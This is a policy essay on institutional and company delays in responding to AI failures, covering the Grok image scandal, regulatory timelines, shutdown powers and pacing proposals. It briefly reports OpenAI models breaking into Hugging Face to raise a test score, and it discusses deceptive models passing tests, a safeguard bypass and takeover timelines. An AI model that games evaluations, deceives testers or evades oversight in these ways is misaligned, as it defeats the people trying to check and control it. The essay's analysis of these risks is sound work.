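Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that replies to users' posts. In late 2025 users began asking it to undress people in photographs, including children. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. The British internet regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, the earliest date by which an outside record shows X had been warned. On 15 January Ofcom (2026) reported that X said it had taken measures to stop the account from making intimate images of people.

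The delay was 21 days from the first images in the study, or ten days from when X demonstrably knew. Both figures depend on X's own statement that the measures were in place, and Ofcom kept investigating.

X might have recognised the danger before any of these images appeared if it had assessed its risks properly. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The table leaves out this part of the delay, which could well be the longest, because nobody can put an exact date on a warning that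 a proper assessment would have produced.

### A company's change, a regulator's decision and a new law

Three kinds of response to Grok ran at very different speeds. Counting all of them from 5 January makes them comparable.

| Response | Status | Days since 5 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X changes what Grok's account can do | Done by 15 January, according to X | 10 |
| Ofcom decides whether X broke British law | Undecided on 14 October | More than 282 |
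| The EU bans AI tools that undress people in images | In application from 2 December | 331 |
| The European Commission decides whether X broke EU law | Undecided on 3 December | More than 332 |

Ofcom moved quickly at first, opening a formal investigation a week after contacting X and sending the company legally binding requests for information a week later. In February it announced that its researchers would test Grok on X with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must still issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply before deciding. Ofcom (2026) warned in February that such investigations typically take months, and that its decisions will "stick" only if the process is fair.

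That is a good reason for careful procedure, because a decision protects nobody if a court later overturns it. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a provisional finding after nine months. How much harm the delay did depends on whether X's changes worked. If they did, most of the harm had stopped by mid-January, and the investigation is mainly about penalties and future conduct. Otherwise, people were still being harmed during the investigation.

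Counting only formal decisions would also understate what regulators achieve. X announced its measures three days after Ofcom opened the investigation, although the public outrage at the time could also have been the cause. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records a clearer example. X sometimes showed age-restricted pornography to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults, and it corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it, without a formal order.

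Legislators passed the new law before either regulator had reached a decision, which is unusual. They did this by adding the ban to a bill that was already under way, a package to simplify the EU's AI Act that the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025, before the outcry over Grok. A separate bill would probably have taken longer. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the regulation was signed on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The signing came 184 days after 5 January, and companies then had another 147 days before the ban applied.

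The same regulation also postponed the main obligations for many high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027. "High-risk" is a legal category for sensitive uses such as hiring.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the ban, since the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required X to reduce the same risks. This is a strong point about Grok's account on X, but the act's duties to assess and reduce such risks fall on very large services, while the ban also covers tools offered elsewhere. Britain had a similar gap. Ofcom could investigate X, where users share images with each other, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, and better enforcement cannot shorten a delay when no regulator has the power to act.

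### Measuring delay in legislation

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 proposed and enacted American federal documents about AI. It notes that several took over a year to get from proposal to enactment, including three that took 664, 445 and 435 days. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

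These figures are a poor measure of how quickly Congress responds to failures, because they are examples of slow cases, not an average. The 664-day example is a provision about fellowships in flood research that mentions AI as a possible topic, and the 445-day one is a law on training government purchasing staff. Neither was a response to an AI failure. The count also starts when a measure is proposed, so it leaves out the time legislators took to notice a problem, and it excludes bills that never passed.

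An enacted law may do little about a risk it mentions. Hung and colleagues found that most documents that mention a risk give it no more than a few sentences. Of the 38 that mention AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, only ten describe governance measures in detail. The researchers caution that general laws, which their collection leaves out, may address some of the same risks.

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) counts about 610 days from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the EU AI Act's entry into force in August 2024. But a product launch is not a warning sign, and the European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT launched. The Act took almost 1,200 days from proposal to entry into force.

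The same paper simulates two ways of reducing the social burden of a late law. Passing the law a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2%, while halving a two-year phase-in cuts it by 30.3%. The second figure is smaller mainly because the phase-in is gradual, so shortening it by a year brings its midpoint forward by only six months. Each six months gained cuts the burden by about 30% to 32% in both cases, so time saved at either stage has nearly the same effect in this model.

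Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes indicators that could replace such rough counts. The paper is about robots and other machines that combine AI with physical work, and mostly about their effects on employment. Liu divides the delay into three parts:

- *Observational lag* is the time until the use of the machines and its effects become reliably visible.
- *Institutional lag* is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response.
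- *Distributive lag* is the time until support reaches the workers or regions affected.

Liu also wants to record what share of deployments the authorities can see, because a government may respond quickly to the few cases it knows about and miss the rest, which speed figures alone would not show.

The length of the lag depends on what counts as a substantive response. Under Liu's definition, opening a formal regulatory review ends the lag, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. By that standard, Ofcom took seven days to respond to Grok. If only a step that removes the hazard counts, the lag had not ended after 282 days. Liu's standard helps show whether an agency is paying attention, but an agency could do well on it by opening many investigations and finishing none.

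Liu also suggests automatic triggers for reviews. In a warehouse example, a review would begin if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. The thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested them or used the indicators to measure a real delay.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Several laws now set deadlines, in days, for companies to report AI incidents. As of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted such rules specifically for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

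| Rule | Time allowed for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Most high-risk obligations postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | 15 days for serious harm to health; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In use by companies that signed it |
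| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

All of these deadlines are for reporting. A company that discovers a fault, reports it on day 15 and corrects it on day 200 has met the 15-day deadline. The European code asks companies to send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, but it sets no deadline for resolving it.

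The AI Act comes closest to setting a deadline for action. After reporting a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate and take corrective action "without delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days. The national authority then has seven days from receiving the report to take "appropriate measures". This limits how long the authority can take to decide, but it chooses the measure and doesn't have to order the system's withdrawal. The rule will also have little effect until the postponed obligations for high-risk systems apply.

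Most of the failures in the first table would not have triggered these duties. SB 53, for example, covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but not a chatbot that flatters people. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o within five days, well before a 15-day deadline would have expired.

Reporting duties can still shorten a delay indirectly, because they give the regulator a record of when the company knew of the failure, which the company cannot later revise. However, The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, warns that without enforcement, reporting rules get incidents documented faster but do not prevent them. It adds that regulators often lack the expertise to interpret the reports and the authority to act on them.

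### Who can order a model restricted or withdrawn

| Authority | What it can do | What it must establish |
|---|---|---|
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspend a driverless-car permit immediately | An unreasonable risk to public safety |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | That the step is necessary and appropriate |
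| Ofcom, through a court | Have a service blocked in Britain, or cut off from payments and advertising | That the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm |
| US government, under a draft bill circulated by Anthropic | Block a model through a court | An imminent catastrophic risk |

Regulators can act fastest when a company needs a permit to operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend Cruise's permits for driverless cars first and hear the company's objections afterwards. Companies don't need a permit to release a chatbot, so a regulator has to build a case before it can stop one.

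The European Commission can act against a general-purpose model without going to court first. It can require a company to reduce an EU-wide risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can fine a company that ignores its demands up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so there is hardly any record of how quickly the Commission uses these powers.

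Ofcom can itself impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Blocking a service requires a court order and is meant for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. A court can make an interim order before the investigation ends, so quick action is possible in an emergency even though the full procedure is slow.

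The United States has no general federal power of this kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as executive and voluntary, with binding rules only for particular sectors or in particular states. NHTSA's authority over Waymo is sectoral. Congress declined in July 2025 to suspend state AI laws for ten years, but an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge them in court and attached conditions to some federal funds.

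Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress in 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

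Requiring a court's approval is useful because millions of people may depend on a model, and a judge can stop a government from withdrawing it on weak evidence or for political reasons. The main problem is the word "imminent". If officials have to wait until a catastrophe is close, they lose most of the time available to respond and must spend part of what remains in court. The European test allows action earlier, when there is serious concern but no immediate danger, though it also produces more false alarms. None of the six failures above was catastrophic, so the power in the draft bill would not have shortened any of those delays.

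The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, may be the most important American authority for failures on that smaller scale. In 2023 a settlement with the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

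These demands count as recognition time because a subpoena obtains documents without changing the product. To force a change, the FTC must either reach a settlement or prove that a company's practice was unfair or deceptive. The FTC is therefore better suited to acting against a company that misled its customers about safety than against one that openly released a dangerous model.

### Undisclosed failures and dates from companies

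All six failures became public, but most AI failures may not. The experts in The Future Society's discussion said that incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Publicity puts pressure on companies to act, so failures that nobody hears about may last longer than these six. But companies may also correct many faults within hours and never mention them, in which case these six could have taken longer than usual to correct. Without a count of the undisclosed cases, an average of the known delays would not show how long corrections usually take.

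Some of these dates are also better supported than others. OpenAI is the only source for the internal timing of its GPT-4o update. Waymo wrote its own chronology, but outsiders can check parts of it against the 12 police citations it lists and footage from Austin's school bus cameras. X's account is the hardest to check. In response to a freedom of information request for X's answers to Ofcom, the regulator cited an exemption that applies regardless of the public interest.

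The Future Society points out that when one company develops a model and another builds it into a product, the developer knows how the model behaves while the other company sees the harm. It adds that confidentiality clauses often stop them from sharing what they know. Each company can therefore truthfully give a late date for when it became aware of a failure, even though together they had the warning much earlier.

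Volunteers run public databases of AI incidents, but Wei and Heim found that these often lack the information needed to learn from a failure. They suggest aviation as a model. NASA collects safety reports on behalf of the FAA, and because it has no power to punish airlines, it can promise anonymity to the people who file them. A similar organization for AI could ask when an employee first noticed the fault, a date that is missing for most of the failures in the table.

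## Whether institutional delay is what limits the response to AI failures

In most of the timed AI failures, the company corrected its product before any regulator had reached a decision. Many people still expect slow institutions to be the reason that a more serious failure goes on too long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens AI's encounter with politics to two hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

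1. Serious AI failures will give warning signs.
2. Somebody can have a technical fix or a shutdown ready within the response window.
3. Institutions take longer than the window to order it.
4. Nobody can shorten that delay enough in time.

Together, the premises imply that the window for a response is longer than the technical minimum but shorter than the actual delay, and will remain so. Institutional delay would therefore be what limits the response. How well each premise holds depends largely on how quickly the harm develops.

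### Whether there will be a warning

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get a higher score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI saw the dangerous ability before it did great damage, and acted on it.

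The same episode also counts against the premise. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months during training, and that the company found out only because of the breach. The total delay doesn't include those months because it is measured from the first warning sign.

Some harms are hard to see from outside even when they are common. Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute told a conference panel that it took whistleblowers' reports and internal studies to produce enough evidence for action on social media harms. He said chatbots are harder still because the conversations are often one-to-one (Bracy 2026, *AI risks are here*). In such cases, the only warning may be in the company's own logs.

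The claim that institutional delay limits the response to AI failures is weakest for the failures people fear most. A model capable enough to recognise a test, and with a reason to pass it, could behave well until it no longer had to. Unlike faulty products and misuse, which usually leave victims who complain, a deceptive model might give institutions no warning to act on, so there would be no delay to measure.

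### Whether a fix or a shutdown would be ready

A developer can technically switch off a model that runs on its own computers in a day or less. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers by the day after a government order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, there is no limit to how long withdrawal could take, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

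A shutdown also does little about a capability that several companies are close to reaching. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement says the world does not yet have the technical or governance tools to slow all the leading developers together. If this is right, the minimum time technically needed for an industry-wide stop includes the time to build those tools, which could easily be months.

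A permanent fix could take far longer. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its members do not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make a superintelligent AI share human aims. They believe that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Amodei is more hopeful and thinks it is possible to build such systems safely.

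If a reliable method of alignment is ten years away and dangerous systems are two years away, the limit on fixing the problem is technology, and faster governments could not change that. Governments could still contain the hazard by stopping development, and then their speed would matter a great deal. People who say that institutions are too slow to deal with the most powerful future systems usually mean too slow to contain them in this way.

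### Failures that take minutes

Even ordinary software can cause serious harm before people have time to meet and decide how to respond. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Its technicians had installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old, defective function, which incoming orders accidentally activated. The function kept buying and selling after it had filled those orders, making more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

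Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so to keep its losses to $20 million it would have had to stop trading within two minutes, which is too little time to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. In one attempt to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Withdrawing the update did not fix them, because someone had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals were disrupted, and both took days to recover.

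In both cases, the time available to respond after the harm began was shorter than the minimum time technically needed for a human response, so technology was the limit. An AI system that trades, or changes other companies' software, could do damage just as fast.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. Counting from the first email, the firm had about an hour and a half to act, long enough to switch off a server. But the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them, so the firm's own failure to recognize the problem limited its response.

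### Deciding before the event

Those who blame slow institutions can reply that if nobody can decide during such a failure, somebody has to decide beforehand, and a slow institution does harm by preparing too late. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, applies this argument to slowing AI development, warning that without groundwork laid in advance, countries and companies would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

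Knight had set a $2 million limit in advance on the account that collected the faulty trades, but had not connected the account to anything that would stop trading. The firm ended up holding positions worth about $6.65 billion. At the average pace at which those positions grew, an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. Stock exchanges had been using automatic halts since 1988.

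In November 2010, 21 months before the loss, the Securities and Exchange Commission had already adopted a rule requiring brokers to have effective risk controls. It later fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule. The problem was getting firms to follow the rule, and a faster legislature would not have solved it.

CrowdStrike could have protected most of its customers by releasing the update in stages. If it had sent the file to 1% of the computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later adopted staged releases for such updates.

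The reply about preparation is sound, but it needs a limit. Somebody could have done something sooner about nearly any disaster, so if delay can be counted from any date, every failure becomes an institutional one. Blaming late preparation is fair only if people already knew of a specific precaution and had good enough reason to pay for it. Automatic trading limits and staged releases meet both conditions, but a safeguard against an AI behaviour that no one had yet imagined would not.

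Governments have begun to make some AI decisions earlier. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a framework that lets officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and officials were still developing the framework a month later, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

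### Failures that last days or weeks

The best evidence that governments can act quickly comes from the same month. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that let the model discover software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. Congress had given no agency a general power to withdraw an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier. To comply, Anthropic closed both models to everyone. On 30 June it made Fable 5 widely available again and began restoring Mythos 5 to a group of government-approved American organisations.

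A government order led to a model's withdrawal within days of its release, which does not fit the picture of slow institutions. But it's less clear that the order removed the hazard. According to Tech Policy Press, which called export controls a "blunt tool", Anthropic said the same bypass affected models that had been on the market for months. If Anthropic was right, either the danger had been present for months and the order dealt with only part of it, or the danger was too small to justify the order.

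Acting quickly also made the response less clear. Just Security argued that unless the government considers broader safety regulation, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off directives, which keep industry and the public from knowing what the threat is. Other developers could not tell from such a directive what to correct in their own models. But the order was reversible, which is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for it.

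Company delay usually limited the response in the other short episodes. OpenAI could restore an old model in a day, but its whole response took at least five. Waymo could have paused service during school bus hours long before its new software was ready. X took ten days from Ofcom's first contact to change what Grok's account would do, though switching off a feature should be faster than that. In each case, keeping harm within a strict limit required action within a few days at most, and the company had the means to act that quickly.

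For many of these failures, then, institutions were too slow only if "institutions" includes the companies, and that changes the remedy. Faster legislation would not have helped with GPT-4o, but an OpenAI rule allowing testers' doubts to delay a launch might have prevented the episode.

### Capabilities that advance faster than rules

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human deliberation and institutions would not speed up to match. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days. If events had moved ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had just over one day to respond. The EU AI Act took nearly 1,200 days to go from proposal to entry into force. At the faster pace, that period would contain as much technological change as 33 ordinary years.

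Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine, which gives institutions time to respond.

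Their argument is strong for harms that arise once hospitals, courts or power grids rely on AI. It is weaker for criminals, who need no one's approval to adopt a tool, and weakest for AI research, where the developer is also the first user. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

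Whether there is time for new rules depends on which forecast is right. *AI Takeoff*, a forum post by ronbodkin (2026), models AI that quickly gets better at research whose results are easy to measure. If it improves as quickly at judging whether those results matter in real use, AI that surpasses top experts in nearly everything arrives in June 2027. If that judgement improves at a sixth of the speed, the date is February 2029. An older and simpler forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), put nearly full automation of AI research in late 2032.

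The table below compares each date with how long two laws took, counting from November 2026, the month of METR's estimate. The EU's ban on tools that undress people in images began to apply 11 months after Ofcom first contacted X, and the AI Act entered into force about 39 months after it was proposed.

| Forecast date | Time left from November 2026 | A law that takes 11 months | A law that takes 39 months |
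|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 7 months | Too late | Too late |
| February 2029 | 27 months | In time | Too late |
| Late 2032 | About 6 years | In time | In time |

The forecasts concern slightly different milestones, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact month. If the earliest date is right, only a company's own decision or an emergency order like the one in June could arrive in time. If the middle date is right, a legislature could act in time at its fastest but not at its usual speed, so its speed is clearly what limits the response. If the latest date is right, a legislature has enough time, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

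Counting from November 2026 favors governments, because researchers had published detailed warnings about automated AI research well before then, and the employees' statement came out in July. An earlier start date lengthens the window, but it also means part of the delay has already passed.

The early dates also have support outside these models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the American alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, writing good laws is mainly useful as preparation for what follows the pause.

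### What a six-week delay buys

Companies can also lengthen the window by slowing down. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage giving the reasons, which were mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

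The next day Lifland published an estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and it is so small because of how that model works.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the version from a year earlier. That version extends the trend in how long a programming task AI can complete to predict when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how quickly AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but new ideas become harder to find and companies have limited computing power for experiments. The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions to produce a range of dates and a median.

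Anthropic's delay stops very little of that loop. Its researchers continue to run experiments with the help of existing models, and they can use what they learn when pretraining starts in January. The company mainly loses the new model's help with research during the weeks that the model is late. A loss of two to three days out of 42 is about 5% to 7% of the progress it would otherwise have made in that time. If going without the new model slowed research by 20% instead, the loss would be about eight days.

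Other proposals have larger effects because they slow every new model, or research as a whole.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 37 days for superintelligence | Lifland; Gould and Bostock |
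| A 60-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 126 days for superintelligence | Lifland; Gould and Bostock |
| A 15% cap on the share of computing power used to improve capabilities | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes that the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and explains that waiting has a limited effect because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. It adds that Amodei had earlier spoken of the benefits of an extra year or two, which these waits would not provide. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*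 (Häggström, 2026) criticises the 14-day wait more harshly, comparing it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

The cap is the only measure in the table that gives enough time for a new law. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities, so a 15% cap would cut that work by about three-quarters. An extra year, added to the seven months left before June 2027, would leave enough time for a law that takes 11 months but not for one that takes 39. The cap would also require companies to disclose how they use their computers and let auditors check. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes the ideal as a cap combined with a rule that keeps the newest models out of AI research. The cap slows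 progress at once, while the rule has more effect in the long term.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's settings are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Less than three months before METR's November estimate, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the estimate implied. Such errors affect the predicted dates more than they affect the estimated effect of a delay, because they appear in both the delayed and undelayed runs. The two-to-three-day figure is most sensitive to how much research depends on the newest AI model, and that dependence is growing. Lifland also thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay.

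Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is describing how much six weeks matters to a company in a close race, and Lifland is describing how much time the rest of the world gains. Even if one company stops completely, it can delay a capability only until another company reaches it. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, the rest of the world gains about three months. If a company that is not in the lead stops, the rest of the world may gain no time.

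Anthropic was trying to do more than delay capabilities. Its staff also have six more weeks to secure the weights before the next model exists, and that work is worth the same whether or not dangerous capabilities arrive three days later than they otherwise would. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, said of earlier slowdowns that ad hoc decisions are a good first step, but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing and companies have to use the extra time to put serious controls in place (Fortune, 2026).

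Two or three days is very little time for an institution. It is less than 1% of the 331 days between Ofcom's first contact with X and the start of the EU's ban, and even that interval was quick for legislation.

### Whether a warning shot would speed things up

The last premise, that nobody can cut the delay enough, is a prediction about politics. Some people expect a "warning shot", a failure that is alarming but not catastrophic, to make governments act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, doubted this in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He pointed out that even a pandemic had not led governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists can make viruses more dangerous to study them. The US government did order limits on federal funding for such research in May 2025, more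 than five years after the pandemic began.

Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had drawn a similar lesson in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). Krakovna doubted that gradual AI development would be much safer without more competent institutions. Many people hoped it would let society learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem, but governments had all of those opportunities with COVID-19 and used them badly.

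Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the comparison was too pessimistic. In the pandemic, governments faced many new problems at once and had weeks to solve them. Shah expected fewer surprises from AI and more time for decisions. Developers could also prevent an alignment failure, while governments had little chance of preventing the pandemic once the virus was spreading.

The 2026 forecasts have weakened Shah's point about time, at least for anyone who accepts the early dates. The point about prevention still holds, because only a handful of companies decide whether to train the most powerful models, and no health ministry ever had so few actors to control.

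Events in 2026 suggest that warnings bring emergency measures sooner than lasting rules. The breach at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause training, and a report from Amazon led to an order against Anthropic's models within days of their release. By the start of December, neither event had led to a binding American law on training powerful models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, lockdowns likewise came within weeks, while reforms took years. Simon MacDougall, who chaired the panel that Bracy reports, said that the biggest event does not always drive new regulation, because timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter.

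A warning is therefore more useful if the rules are already drafted. The EU banned the undressing tools in under a year because it could add the ban to a bill already in progress. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to slow AI development at some point, whatever experts advise. He argues that if nobody works out good mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt flawed ones. The June export-control order is a fairly good example of such a flawed mechanism.

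Some proposals would also shorten particular stages. Amodei wants the law to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the same access as employees. This could reduce recognition time, because the evaluators would not have to wait for a company to report a problem. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases, which would reduce decision time if the procedure were quick. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes over individual decisions, since nobody can yet measure these risks well.

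The delay can sometimes be cut, since governments have acted on AI within days when they used an existing power against one company. But nobody has shown that several governments can agree on a limit and verify it within a year, and the pessimists' argument depends mostly on that case.

### How fair the older comparisons are

Aircraft regulators are in some ways the best placed to respond quickly, because a crash is obvious and the FAA already had the authority to ground every aircraft of a type. The FAA still took 135 days after the first 737 MAX crash to ground the model. Most AI developers need no permit, and many AI harms leave no such obvious evidence, so one might expect AI regulators to be slower.

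AI products also change much faster than aircraft. The design of the 387 MAX aircraft in service stayed essentially the same from month to month, so every flight added evidence about it. An AI company may replace its model several times during a single investigation. By the time a regulator has tested one version, customers may be using another, and the regulator has to work out which findings still apply. But evidence about AI can accumulate much faster than evidence from flights, because testers can repeat a dangerous conversation a thousand times in an afternoon without hurting anybody.

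Epidemics are a better comparison when harm leads to more harm. If progress in AI speeds up AI research, delay does more harm with each month that passes, as it did in March 2020. But unlike a virus, an AI system has a developer who can switch it off and who has a commercial reason not to. There is also no estimate of the doubling time for AI as confident as the one Ferguson's team had for the virus after a few weeks of hospital data.

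Recalls are a poor guide to how long AI corrections take, but they are more useful for understanding why companies wait. Car makers seem to delay recalls because the first company to announce one loses the most stock market value. Similarly, an AI developer that pauses alone loses ground to competitors. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees, describes this pressure on both companies and countries. It proposes a way for everyone to slow down together, so that no company would have to go first.
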